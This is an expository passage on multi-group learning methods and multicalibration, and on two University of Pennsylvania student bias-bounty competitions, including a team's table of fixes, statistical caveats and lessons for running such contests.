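Tosh and Hsu independently developed an equivalent method, called Prepend, at about the same time. They assume the developer already has a list of groups and a set of candidate predictors. Prepend repeatedly adds a group paired with a predictor that outperforms the current model on that group by more than a set margin, and it stops when no such pair remains. Their limit on the number of rounds is essentially the same as the one in Theorem 10.

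They also prove that a developer can't always work out the right order from each group's size and each predictor's error on each group. They construct two situations that match on all these numbers. Whichever decision list the developer uses, in at least one of the situations some group's error is at least 12.5 percentage points higher than it would be with that group's best predictor. The numbers don't measure how the predictors perform where the groups overlap, so the software has to test the combined model.

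A decision list is simple, but under Tosh and Hsu's guarantee, halving the amount by which it may do worse on a group than that group's best predictor takes eight times as many examples. Their other method, with the guarantee described earlier, needs only four times as many, but it chooses at random among as many predictors as there are training examples, so two people with identical answers could get different predictions.

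More recent work has narrowed this gap. *Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026) adds random noise to each comparison, which reduces the factor of eight to about 5.7 and still produces an ordinary decision list. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) reduces it to four, which is the best possible in general, and can avoid random predictions if the inputs can be put in order. But the model it produces is much more cumbersome. If it consists of 10,000 predictors, each built from 10,000 pairs of a group and a model, one non-random prediction takes 100 million evaluations.

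Zhang and colleagues also tested whether developers should choose a method's settings by overall loss or by the loss of the worst-served group. In their simulation, a fix for one group harmed a smaller group that overlapped with it. With 26,000 training examples, choosing by worst-group loss gave better results for the worst-served group. With only 260, this approach was unreliable because loss estimates for a small group vary so much by chance. A developer with very little data may therefore serve small groups better by choosing settings by overall loss, even though it is a poor measure of how well the model serves them.

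Overlap causes less trouble when groups are nested, as when the developer divides people by race, then by sex within each race, and then by age. *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* (Deng and Hsu, 2024) starts with a predictor for everyone and works down to smaller groups. A smaller group gets its own predictor only if that predictor does significantly better than the one the group would otherwise inherit. On 12 census datasets, this method was about as accurate as Prepend, or more accurate, for almost all groups. On California incomes, Prepend tended to use predictors for very small groups that had too few examples to learn from.

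An organiser could use this method for its own demographic groups before opening a bounty. The method wouldn't suit most submissions, because participants working separately are unlikely to choose groups that fit inside one another.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration is a related standard for models that predict probabilities. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the people it gives a 70% chance of having a high income do have one. But a model can be perfectly calibrated overall and badly wrong for some groups, as *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) points out. A model is multicalibrated if it is also calibrated within every group on a list, including groups that overlap.

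A model can meet this standard without being very useful. Suppose 30% of a group have high incomes, and the model gives every member a 30% chance of having one. It is calibrated for the group, but it doesn't distinguish members with high incomes from the rest, and a participant could easily submit a model that does better. Multicalibration matters most when people act on the probability itself, as when a doctor decides whether a 10% risk justifies an operation.

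A model that gives everyone the true probability is multicalibrated for every group, just as the Bayes optimal model has the lowest possible error for every group. Developers can therefore pursue either standard without deliberately making predictions worse for anyone.

Multicalibration has been tried on a much larger scale than automatically tested bounties. *MCGrad*, by Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), describes a program that Meta uses on hundreds of models. They say that companies had been slow to adopt multicalibration partly because their staff struggled to define the groups to protect. Staff now specify only the features that matter, and the program searches for groups on which the model's probabilities are wrong. Because a correction for some people can make predictions worse for others, the program runs several rounds and stops when the loss on separate data no longer improves.

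The program improved log loss, a measure of how accurate the probabilities are, for 88.7% of more than 120 models. This is good evidence that correcting probabilities within groups needn't make a model worse overall. But log loss is an average over everyone, so the figure doesn't show how many groups benefited or whether any were harmed.

### What "no trade-off" means

Globus-Harris and colleagues say that their method involves no trade-off between overall and group error, or between the errors of different groups. Such trade-offs, the subject of much research on fairness, usually arise because the developer has to choose one model of a fixed type. In the example from Rothblum and Yona, the model has to be a single straight line, although the two groups need different lines. Any choice favours some groups over others, and protecting more groups makes the compromise worse.

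A decision list can use both lines. The list is not a straight line, and it grows as participants find more groups. The developer avoids the trade-off in accuracy by accepting a more complicated model.

Even then, the claim is about average error on groups, so a fix can still make predictions worse for some individuals. A fix that corrects 70 predictions and spoils 10 lowers the group's error overall, but if those 10 people were treated as a separate group, the same fix would raise that group's error from zero to 100%.

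The claim also applies only to the loss that the organiser chose. Suppose a lender's model wrongly refuses loans to 10 members of a group and approves loans to 20 who will default. A fix raises the wrongful refusals to 18 and cuts the bad approvals to 4. If the loss counts all mistakes equally, this is an improvement because the total falls from 30 to 22, even though the model now wrongly refuses almost twice as many people.

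### Long lists and protected attributes

A decision list takes fairly little compute to run when its rules are simple. The software may have to check every group, but it then runs only one predictor. With ε at 0.02, the list can't exceed 100 entries, including repairs. Running the list takes more compute if the rules are large models, as they may be for images.

Maintenance is likely to be a bigger problem. The organiser has to maintain working copies of predictors written by many people, and removing one can affect every repair that points to it. Overfitting also tends to get worse as the list grows. In the census experiments, the gap between errors on training and test data generally widened with each round, although it was almost always below 10 percentage points by the end.

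Some accepted fixes may be unusable because applying them requires knowing whether each new person belongs to the group. A bank can't apply a fix for women over 65 unless it knows the applicant's sex and age. Deng and Hsu note that privacy or legal concerns can make such attributes unavailable. If the bank has this information and uses it, a man and a woman with identical finances may get decisions from different predictors. Some people would regard this as discrimination even if it made the decisions more accurate for both sexes, and in some settings the law may forbid it.

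One alternative is to guess membership from other features. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) does this for a model that predicts Californians' incomes without using race. The guesses were slightly wrong for groups such as white women, but they could still be used to calculate a limit on how badly calibrated the model might be for the true groups, which is useful for an audit. Using the guesses to choose predictors, though, is open to much the same objection as using race directly, and it adds mistakes about who belongs to which group.

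If the organiser can't use a protected attribute, it can still accept the finding as evidence that the model performs poorly on the group. It would then need a different fix, such as collecting a feature that explains the errors.

### Large neural networks

Storing a complete new copy of a large language model for each accepted group would take a great deal of space. It takes less space to keep one model and add a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each specialised use. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can choose among more than 1,500 adapters. When a suitable adapter existed, the system did about as well as if it had been told which one to use. Storing a hundred fixes for a language model therefore looks practical.

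Deciding when to use each fix is harder. For tabular data, a rule such as "over 65" gives a definite answer, but for text the rule g is usually another model that can make mistakes. In *Adaptive Minds* (2025), a language model chose the right one of 30 adapters for 59 of 60 questions (98.3%), but its accuracy varied sharply between benchmarks. These adapters were for subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and a medical question is probably easier to recognise than a writer from a group the model performs poorly on.

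Theorem 9 still holds despite mistakes of this kind, because it applies to whichever inputs g selects. But a fix described as helping speakers of a dialect may miss many of them and apply to other people instead.

Another approach corrects a score that estimates whether a language model's answer is right, leaving the model unchanged. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) adjusts these scores to be accurate on average within each group of prompts or responses, such as medical questions. Users would then know when to distrust an answer, but the answer wouldn't improve.

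Developers can also edit the model's weights. *IRepair* (2025) finds the parts of a language model most responsible for an error and changes only those, while limiting how far the output can move from the original model's. *RESCUE* (2026) repairs recurring mistakes, such as errors on one type of maths problem, in models with eight billion parameters, then checks for changes on other benchmarks. Neither method needs a rule g when the model is in use, so developers wouldn't have to ask about anyone's race or sex.

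However, changing the weights can affect predictions for everybody. A decision list leaves predictions outside the group unchanged, but after editing weights the developer has to check whether anything else got worse. *IRepair* measures this by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text on average. That average could stay the same while the model got worse at one dialect, so an organiser that edits weights should also remeasure the error for every group it has already fixed.

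## What two student competitions found

The University of Pennsylvania tried out bias bounties with automatic testing in 2022 and 2023, as projects in a course on ethical algorithm design. Michael Kearns, who taught the course, is one of the scheme's inventors. In both years, students searched US census data for groups on which a model performed poorly and submitted a better model for each group.

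### The 2022 class event

Kearns (2022) set aside the first week of March in *Ethical Algorithm Design CIS 423/523* to introduce the project. Eighty-three students took part in 36 teams. The course required only some exposure to programming, so their quantitative backgrounds varied widely. Each team received one of two census datasets, each with its own prediction task, and could look for groups however it liked.

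The organisers had little time, so they simplified the scheme. Each team got its own notebook (a document that combines code with its results) with search tools and software for testing and adding fixes, so teams didn't build on each other's work or race to submit the same finding. The notebook also showed each submission's score on the held-out data, even when the software rejected the submission, which removed the usual protection against overfitting.

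Globus-Harris and colleagues report that virtually all of the most successful teams combined automation with groups they had found by exploring the data. Teams that used only algorithms, including algorithms like the researchers' own, reduced error less. The researchers had no obvious reason to want this result, which makes it a bit more credible. But they call their findings informal, and they don't say how many teams used each approach or how large the difference was. The stronger students may also have been the ones who tried both approaches.

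### One team's 15 fixes

The paper gives the full record of one of the most successful teams. The last column below is an estimate of how many mistakes each fix removed, minus any it introduced. It is based on a held-out set of about 29,300 people, a size consistent with all the published error rates and group weights.

| Fix | Group | Share of people (%) | Group's error (%) | Overall error after (%) | Mistakes removed |
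|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Men | 52.38 | 28.66 → 17.34 | 22.03 | 1,740 |
| 2 | Women | 47.62 | 27.19 → 16.58 | 16.98 | 1,480 |
| 3 | Non-white people aged 17–24 | 5.26 | 4.47 → 4.14 | 16.96 | 5 |
| 4 | Unpaid workers in a family business, over 30 | 0.21 | 22.58 → 14.52 | 16.94 | 5 |
| 5 | Self-employed, business not incorporated | 8.84 | 22.55 → 22.05 | 16.90 | 13 |
| 6 | People over 62 | 11.93 | 23.22 → 22.91 | 16.86 | 11 |
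| 7 | Supervisors of office staff | 0.74 | 30.73 → 26.61 | 16.83 | 9 |
| 8 | Real estate agents | 0.82 | 31.54 → 29.05 | 16.81 | 6 |
| 9 | Supervisors of retail staff | 1.54 | 25.83 → 24.94 | 16.80 | 4 |
| 10 | General office clerks | 1.17 | 21.35 → 18.42 | 16.76 | 10 |
| 11 | Paint, coating and adhesive manufacturing | 1.85 | 17.13 → 16.57 | 16.75 | 3 |
| 12 | Mostly medical technicians born in certain places | 2.55 | 21.26 → 20.32 | 16.71 | 7 |
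| 13 | Accountants working 40 hours a week | 0.76 | 28.83 → 27.93 | 16.71 | 2 |
| 14 | Female secretaries, with some exceptions | 1.29 | 25.86 → 25.33 | 16.70 | 2 |
| 15 | People picked out by a classifier | 0.09 | 56.00 → 32.00 | 16.68 | 6 |

The team cut the overall error from 27.96% to 16.68%, but about 97% of that reduction came from the first two fixes, one for men and one for women. Together these covered everyone in the data, so the team had replaced a weak starting model with two better ones. The improvement is little evidence of bias against either sex, since both began with a high error rate and improved by similar amounts. An organiser paying $1,000 for each percentage point cut from the overall error would have paid about $10,980 for these two fixes and $300 for the other 13 combined.

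After the second fix, the overall error was 17% and the error rates for men and women were less than a percentage point apart. Yet the model was wrong for 31.5% of real estate agents and only 4.5% of young non-white people. The fourth fix reduced the number of mistakes on 62 unpaid family workers from 14 to 9, but lowered the overall error by only 0.02 percentage points. Someone who followed only the overall error would have thought the work was finished after two fixes.

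The last fix reduced one group's error from 56% to 32%, but the overall error only from 16.70% to 16.68%. The figures fit a group of 25 people, with 14 mistakes before the fix and 8 after. The old model did worse than a coin toss on this group, and reversing all its answers would have reduced the error to 44%. It is hard to say who these people are, because the team had trained a classifier to recognise the model's mistakes and the group was whoever the classifier selected.

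A readable description can also be wrong. It is hard to believe that almost one person in 50 works in paint, coating and adhesive manufacturing, so somebody may have misread a census code. The fix could still work, because the software uses the code, not the description.

### Late gains that may be luck

The fix for accountants reduced the number of mistakes among 222 people from 64 to 62. If a worthless model changed 20 of the predictions, with each change equally likely to correct a mistake or make one, it would still have a 41% chance of reducing the total by at least two. A team that tried ten such models could expect about four of them to do this well. The record lists the fixes that the software accepted but not how many attempts the team made.

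The last fix may also be luck, although it looks more impressive. At best, the new model corrected six predictions and spoiled none. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, that would happen one time in 64. If the model instead corrected ten and spoiled four, the chance of doing at least that well would be 9%. Neither result would be surprising after dozens of attempts, especially for a team that could see every score.

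The full acceptance test would have prevented this. With ε set at 0.02, it would have accepted only the fixes for men and women. The next largest, for self-employed people, had a μΔ of 0.00044, about a 34th of the amount required. But the test would also have rejected any real improvements among the 13, and there may well be some. The simplest way to find out would have been to run the final model on records that had not been used to decide which fixes to accept. The organisers set aside data for this in the following year's competition.

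### The 2023 competition

Kearns (2023), in *Ethical Algorithm Design CIS 4230/5230*, told students to read the account of the first event as a preview of their own project, so they could have known from the start that mixed approaches had done best.

The competition that Globus-Harris and colleagues describe in *Diversified Ensembling* had 139 students, mostly in computer science and data science, and lasted slightly over a month. The number of teams is 46 in the abstract but 45 in most of the text. The charts number the teams from 0 to 45, which would make 46.

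The task was to predict annual income in dollars for people in southern US states who earned up to $100,000. The dataset had 485,906 records with 21 features, including race, sex, age and several kinds of disability. Students received 70% of the records. The organisers used 15% to test submissions and kept the remaining 15%, about 72,900 people, to evaluate the models after the competition. The income limit makes the task artificial, since nobody could apply a model to new people without already knowing that they earned no more than $100,000.

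All the teams worked on one shared model. The course staff had trained it with a standard method, and its error was already fairly low. Each team also had a private model, updated only with its own submissions. It began as a decision tree with a single split, which did little better than predicting the same income for everyone. The software tried every submission on both models.

Teams earned points in proportion to how much they reduced the shared model's error. But these points were extra credit, according to the students' instructions, which Globus-Harris and colleagues reprint. The main grade depended partly on the private model's accuracy, and the staff said they were much more interested in how students searched, including what hadn't worked.

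The teams sent in 6,914 submissions, of which 20, from 11 teams, were accepted as fixes to the shared model. The first seven accepted fixes came from Team 12. Team 7 automated a brute-force search and sent in 3,137 submissions, of which apparently only one was accepted, since the paper reports 20 accepted fixes with this team and 19 without it. The other teams had about one fix accepted for every 200 submissions.

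These odds probably make the shared model look harder to improve than it was. Students had good reason to concentrate on their private models, which they successfully updated 896 times. Many submissions that improved on a one-split tree had little chance of improving on the staff's model.

### A lead of $1.83

On the final test, the shared model had an error of 17,010.49, and the best private model, Team 21's, had an error of 17,012.32. The paper calls these figures squared errors, but they must be root mean squared errors in dollars. An average squared error of 17,010 would mean a typical error of only about $130, which is far too small for predicting someone's income from census data. The students' instructions also list root mean squared error as the measure. The typical error was therefore about $17,000, and the shared model won by $1.83, or about 0.01%.

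That is too little to show that it was really better. If the two models' predictions typically differed by $1,000, chance alone would typically move the gap between their scores by about $4. The researchers did find that, for many people, the leading private models' predictions differed substantially from the shared model's.

The shared model had a much larger lead on the data that the organisers used to accept fixes.

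| Model | Error on data used to accept fixes | Error on fresh data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | $16,900 | $17,010 | $110 |
| Team 21 | $16,948 | $17,012 | $64 |
| Team 10 | $16,998 | $17,039 | $41 |

Every model in the top ten did worse on the fresh data, so those people's incomes may simply have been harder to predict. But the average difference was $67 for the top ten private models and $110 for the shared one, probably because the shared model could pick from everyone's submissions, which gave it more chances to accept one that did well by luck. The organisers also displayed the private models' errors on these data throughout the competition and announced how much each fix improved the shared model, so students got much more information than the original scheme would have given them.

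The paper says the shared model could win only because it combined the work of several teams. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the lead was so small and the shared model had also started from the staff's much better predictor. Models can also be combined without a bias bounty. The researchers found that the winners had combined several models of their own in five of the last eight Kaggle competitions with cash prizes and published models.

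The close scores reflect average error, so two models can have almost the same error over 72,900 people while predicting quite different incomes for the same person. If a lender used such predictions, the choice between two almost equally accurate models could decide who got a loan.

### Whether specialising helped

A team could name everyone as its group and submit a better general model, as in an ordinary machine-learning contest, without looking for smaller groups. Team 10 did this after trying some smaller groups. Each of its six successful updates replaced its whole private model, and it finished fifth among the teams, $26 behind the winner. Team 39 made 35 successful updates and finished 61 cents behind Team 10.

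The researchers conclude that specialising helped, since the winning team specialised and most successful updates covered only part of the data. But Team 10 lost by $26, about 0.15% of the error, and may have lost for other reasons, such as a weaker choice of training method. Its result suggests that on this dataset a good general model could do almost as well on average as many fixes for separate groups.

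The repairs are better evidence for specialising. Late in the competition, some teams improved the shared model with fixes that covered everyone. Each time, an earlier version was still more accurate for some group already on the list, so the software restored that version for the group's members. Switching everyone to the new model would have lowered the average error but made predictions worse for those groups.

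The shared model's error also varied widely between groups, from roughly $8,000 to $20,000. The paper reports that some groups' errors changed considerably even though the overall error hardly moved. On the data used to accept fixes, the software kept each group's error from rising after the group joined the list. The fresh data mostly showed the same pattern. The exceptions were a slight change for the first group, which contained less than 1% of the people, and the last group, which contained less than 0.1%, or at most about 70 people in the test. No other fix followed the last group's, so that fix had probably made predictions for the group worse, which makes the last gain the least trustworthy, as in 2022.

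A small group can have a disproportionate effect on this measure because squaring gives extra weight to large errors. Suppose 1% of people had a typical error of $20,000, and a fix reduced it to $15,000. The overall error would fall by about $52, more than the $46 gap between the first and tenth teams. Such a small gap among so many teams suggests that few fixes of this size remained, or that students couldn't find them. The students wrote that choosing a group size was difficult. A model trained on a very small group tends to overfit, while a large group may have no pattern that the general model has missed.

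### The groups that students chose

About 85% of the teams used what they knew about society to choose groups. Most of them tried race, sex and age, while some concentrated on education or disability. Of the 821 submissions that used race, 327 were about African Americans. When students defined a group by sex, they chose women 96% of the time.

Many students explained that these groups might earn less because of discrimination. The researchers warn that this reasoning confuses unequal pay with inaccurate predictions. Suppose women in some job earn $24,000 on average, and equally qualified men earn $28,000. A model with enough data can learn the difference and predict both groups' incomes equally well. The pay gap is unfair, but the model has no avoidable error for a participant to find. Knowing who suffers discrimination is therefore only a rough guide to where an income model will be wrong.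 That knowledge would probably be more useful for a task such as face recognition, where people can notice the mistakes themselves.

Twenty-two teams made 95 submissions that used the feature for hearing difficulty, and every one selected people without a hearing difficulty. The census codes "yes" as 1 and "no" as 2, so the students may have assumed that the higher number meant having the difficulty. More than 11,000 people in the data, about 2.3%, had a hearing difficulty, but no team used this feature to test how well the model worked for them. An organiser who saw 95 submissions about hearing might reasonably have concluded that participants had searched this group thoroughly. Plain labels such as "has difficulty hearing" would have been easy to provide.

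Students also submitted 222 updates in which the group was the whole dataset. In 42 of these, a complicated formula happened to include everyone, for instance by accepting anyone who was a woman or a man. A misplaced bracket or a program that generates rules could cause this. Software could catch such errors by showing participants how many people a rule selects, along with a few examples, before they submit it.

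### Searching by hand and by program

Excluding Team 7, programs found 21.8% of the groups that students submitted, and 37 teams tried at least one. Submissions with automatically chosen groups succeeded 13.6% of the time, compared with 25.8% for groups chosen by hand. This agrees with the informal result from 2022.

However, these rates must come mostly from the private models, because the shared model accepted only 19 submissions from these teams. Nearly any sensible model could improve on a one-split tree, so a team that began by picking large, obvious groups by hand would have had easy successes. On the shared model, three of the 19 accepted fixes were automated. If both methods had been equally good, one would expect about four, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

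Automated searches in 2023 mostly used methods such as clustering the model's mistakes. An AI agent can now explore a dataset, interpret the columns and write the code, which is much closer to what the mixed teams did. The two competitions therefore don't show that a bounty today would need people to search by hand.

### Running the competition

The organisers built their platform on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. A team uploaded its group rule and its model to a cloud service, then filed a request with links to both. The organisers' server downloaded the files, checked them for suspicious instructions, ran them on the hidden data and posted the result as a comment. Because they used GitHub, the organisers did not have to build their own website and login system. They have published the software for others to use.

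Team 7 unintentionally overwhelmed the server with submissions, so other teams had to wait in a long queue for their results. A daily submission limit would prevent this, and the researchers hope it would also make people check their work before sending it.

Mismatched software versions caused a lot of frustration. If a student's version of Python or a package differed from the server's, the server often rejected the submission with a "security" error. This is worse than an ordinary rejection because a student could give up on a good idea for an unrelated reason. The researchers advise organisers to give everyone a ready-made working environment that matches the server.

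Securing the server is harder, because it has to run code written by strangers. The organisers ran the code inside isolated containers, one of which had no internet connection, but they acknowledge that this didn't fully protect the competition's files. In a class, the staff could trace malicious code to a student and lower their grade. For a public event, the researchers suggest a legal agreement, which would do little to stop an anonymous attacker. A company with sensitive records would need stronger protection before it let outsiders' programs read them.

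Choosing the acceptance threshold is also difficult. The researchers reran the competition with other thresholds, but they could only replay the original submissions and couldn't tell how the students would have responded to each threshold. With a lower one, for example, more teams might have succeeded early and kept working on the shared model. Trials with trusted users have a similar weakness, since a few colleagues may behave differently from a hundred students with a deadline.

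### How far the results apply

The two competitions used different designs, and each was run only once. The researchers say they can't draw statistical conclusions from the second. The inventors of the scheme also ran both events and analysed the results. They reported failures that an interested party might have left out, but a competition run by somebody else would be more convincing.

The students were quite different from the participants a company would want. Most of those in 2023 studied technical subjects, and all were taking a course on fairness. They were also learning as they worked, so experts might have found more. The data were unusually convenient too, with a clear label for each person and named columns for race, sex and disability. A participant working with photographs would find it much harder to define a group.

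Nobody compared either competition with an internal audit with the same resources. If each of the 139 students spent ten hours on the project, they put in almost 1,400 hours, or about eight months of full-time work for one person. An experienced auditor with eight months and the same data might have found everything the students did, and would probably have tested people with hearing difficulties. A fair trial would give staff and outsiders the same starting model and number of hours, then test both sets of fixes on fresh data. The comparison should also include how many groups improved, because the overall errors could again differ by only a dollar or two.

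### Later competitions

The course doesn't seem to have made the bounty an annual event. Kearns assigned reading on bias bounties in 2024 and 2026, but the course pages for those years list no bounty project (Kearns 2024, 2026). Kucenko and colleagues went through 216 Google results and the first 100 from Google Scholar, and their survey includes no programme in which participants submit a group together with a better model for it.

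The closest successor is the 2026 map contest on Zindi. It allows at most 10 submissions a day and 300 in total. The class events had no such limits, and Team 7 sent in more than ten times that total. Like the 2023 competition, the Zindi contest keeps some data back for the final ranking. But participants submit predictions for every area, not fixes for particular groups.
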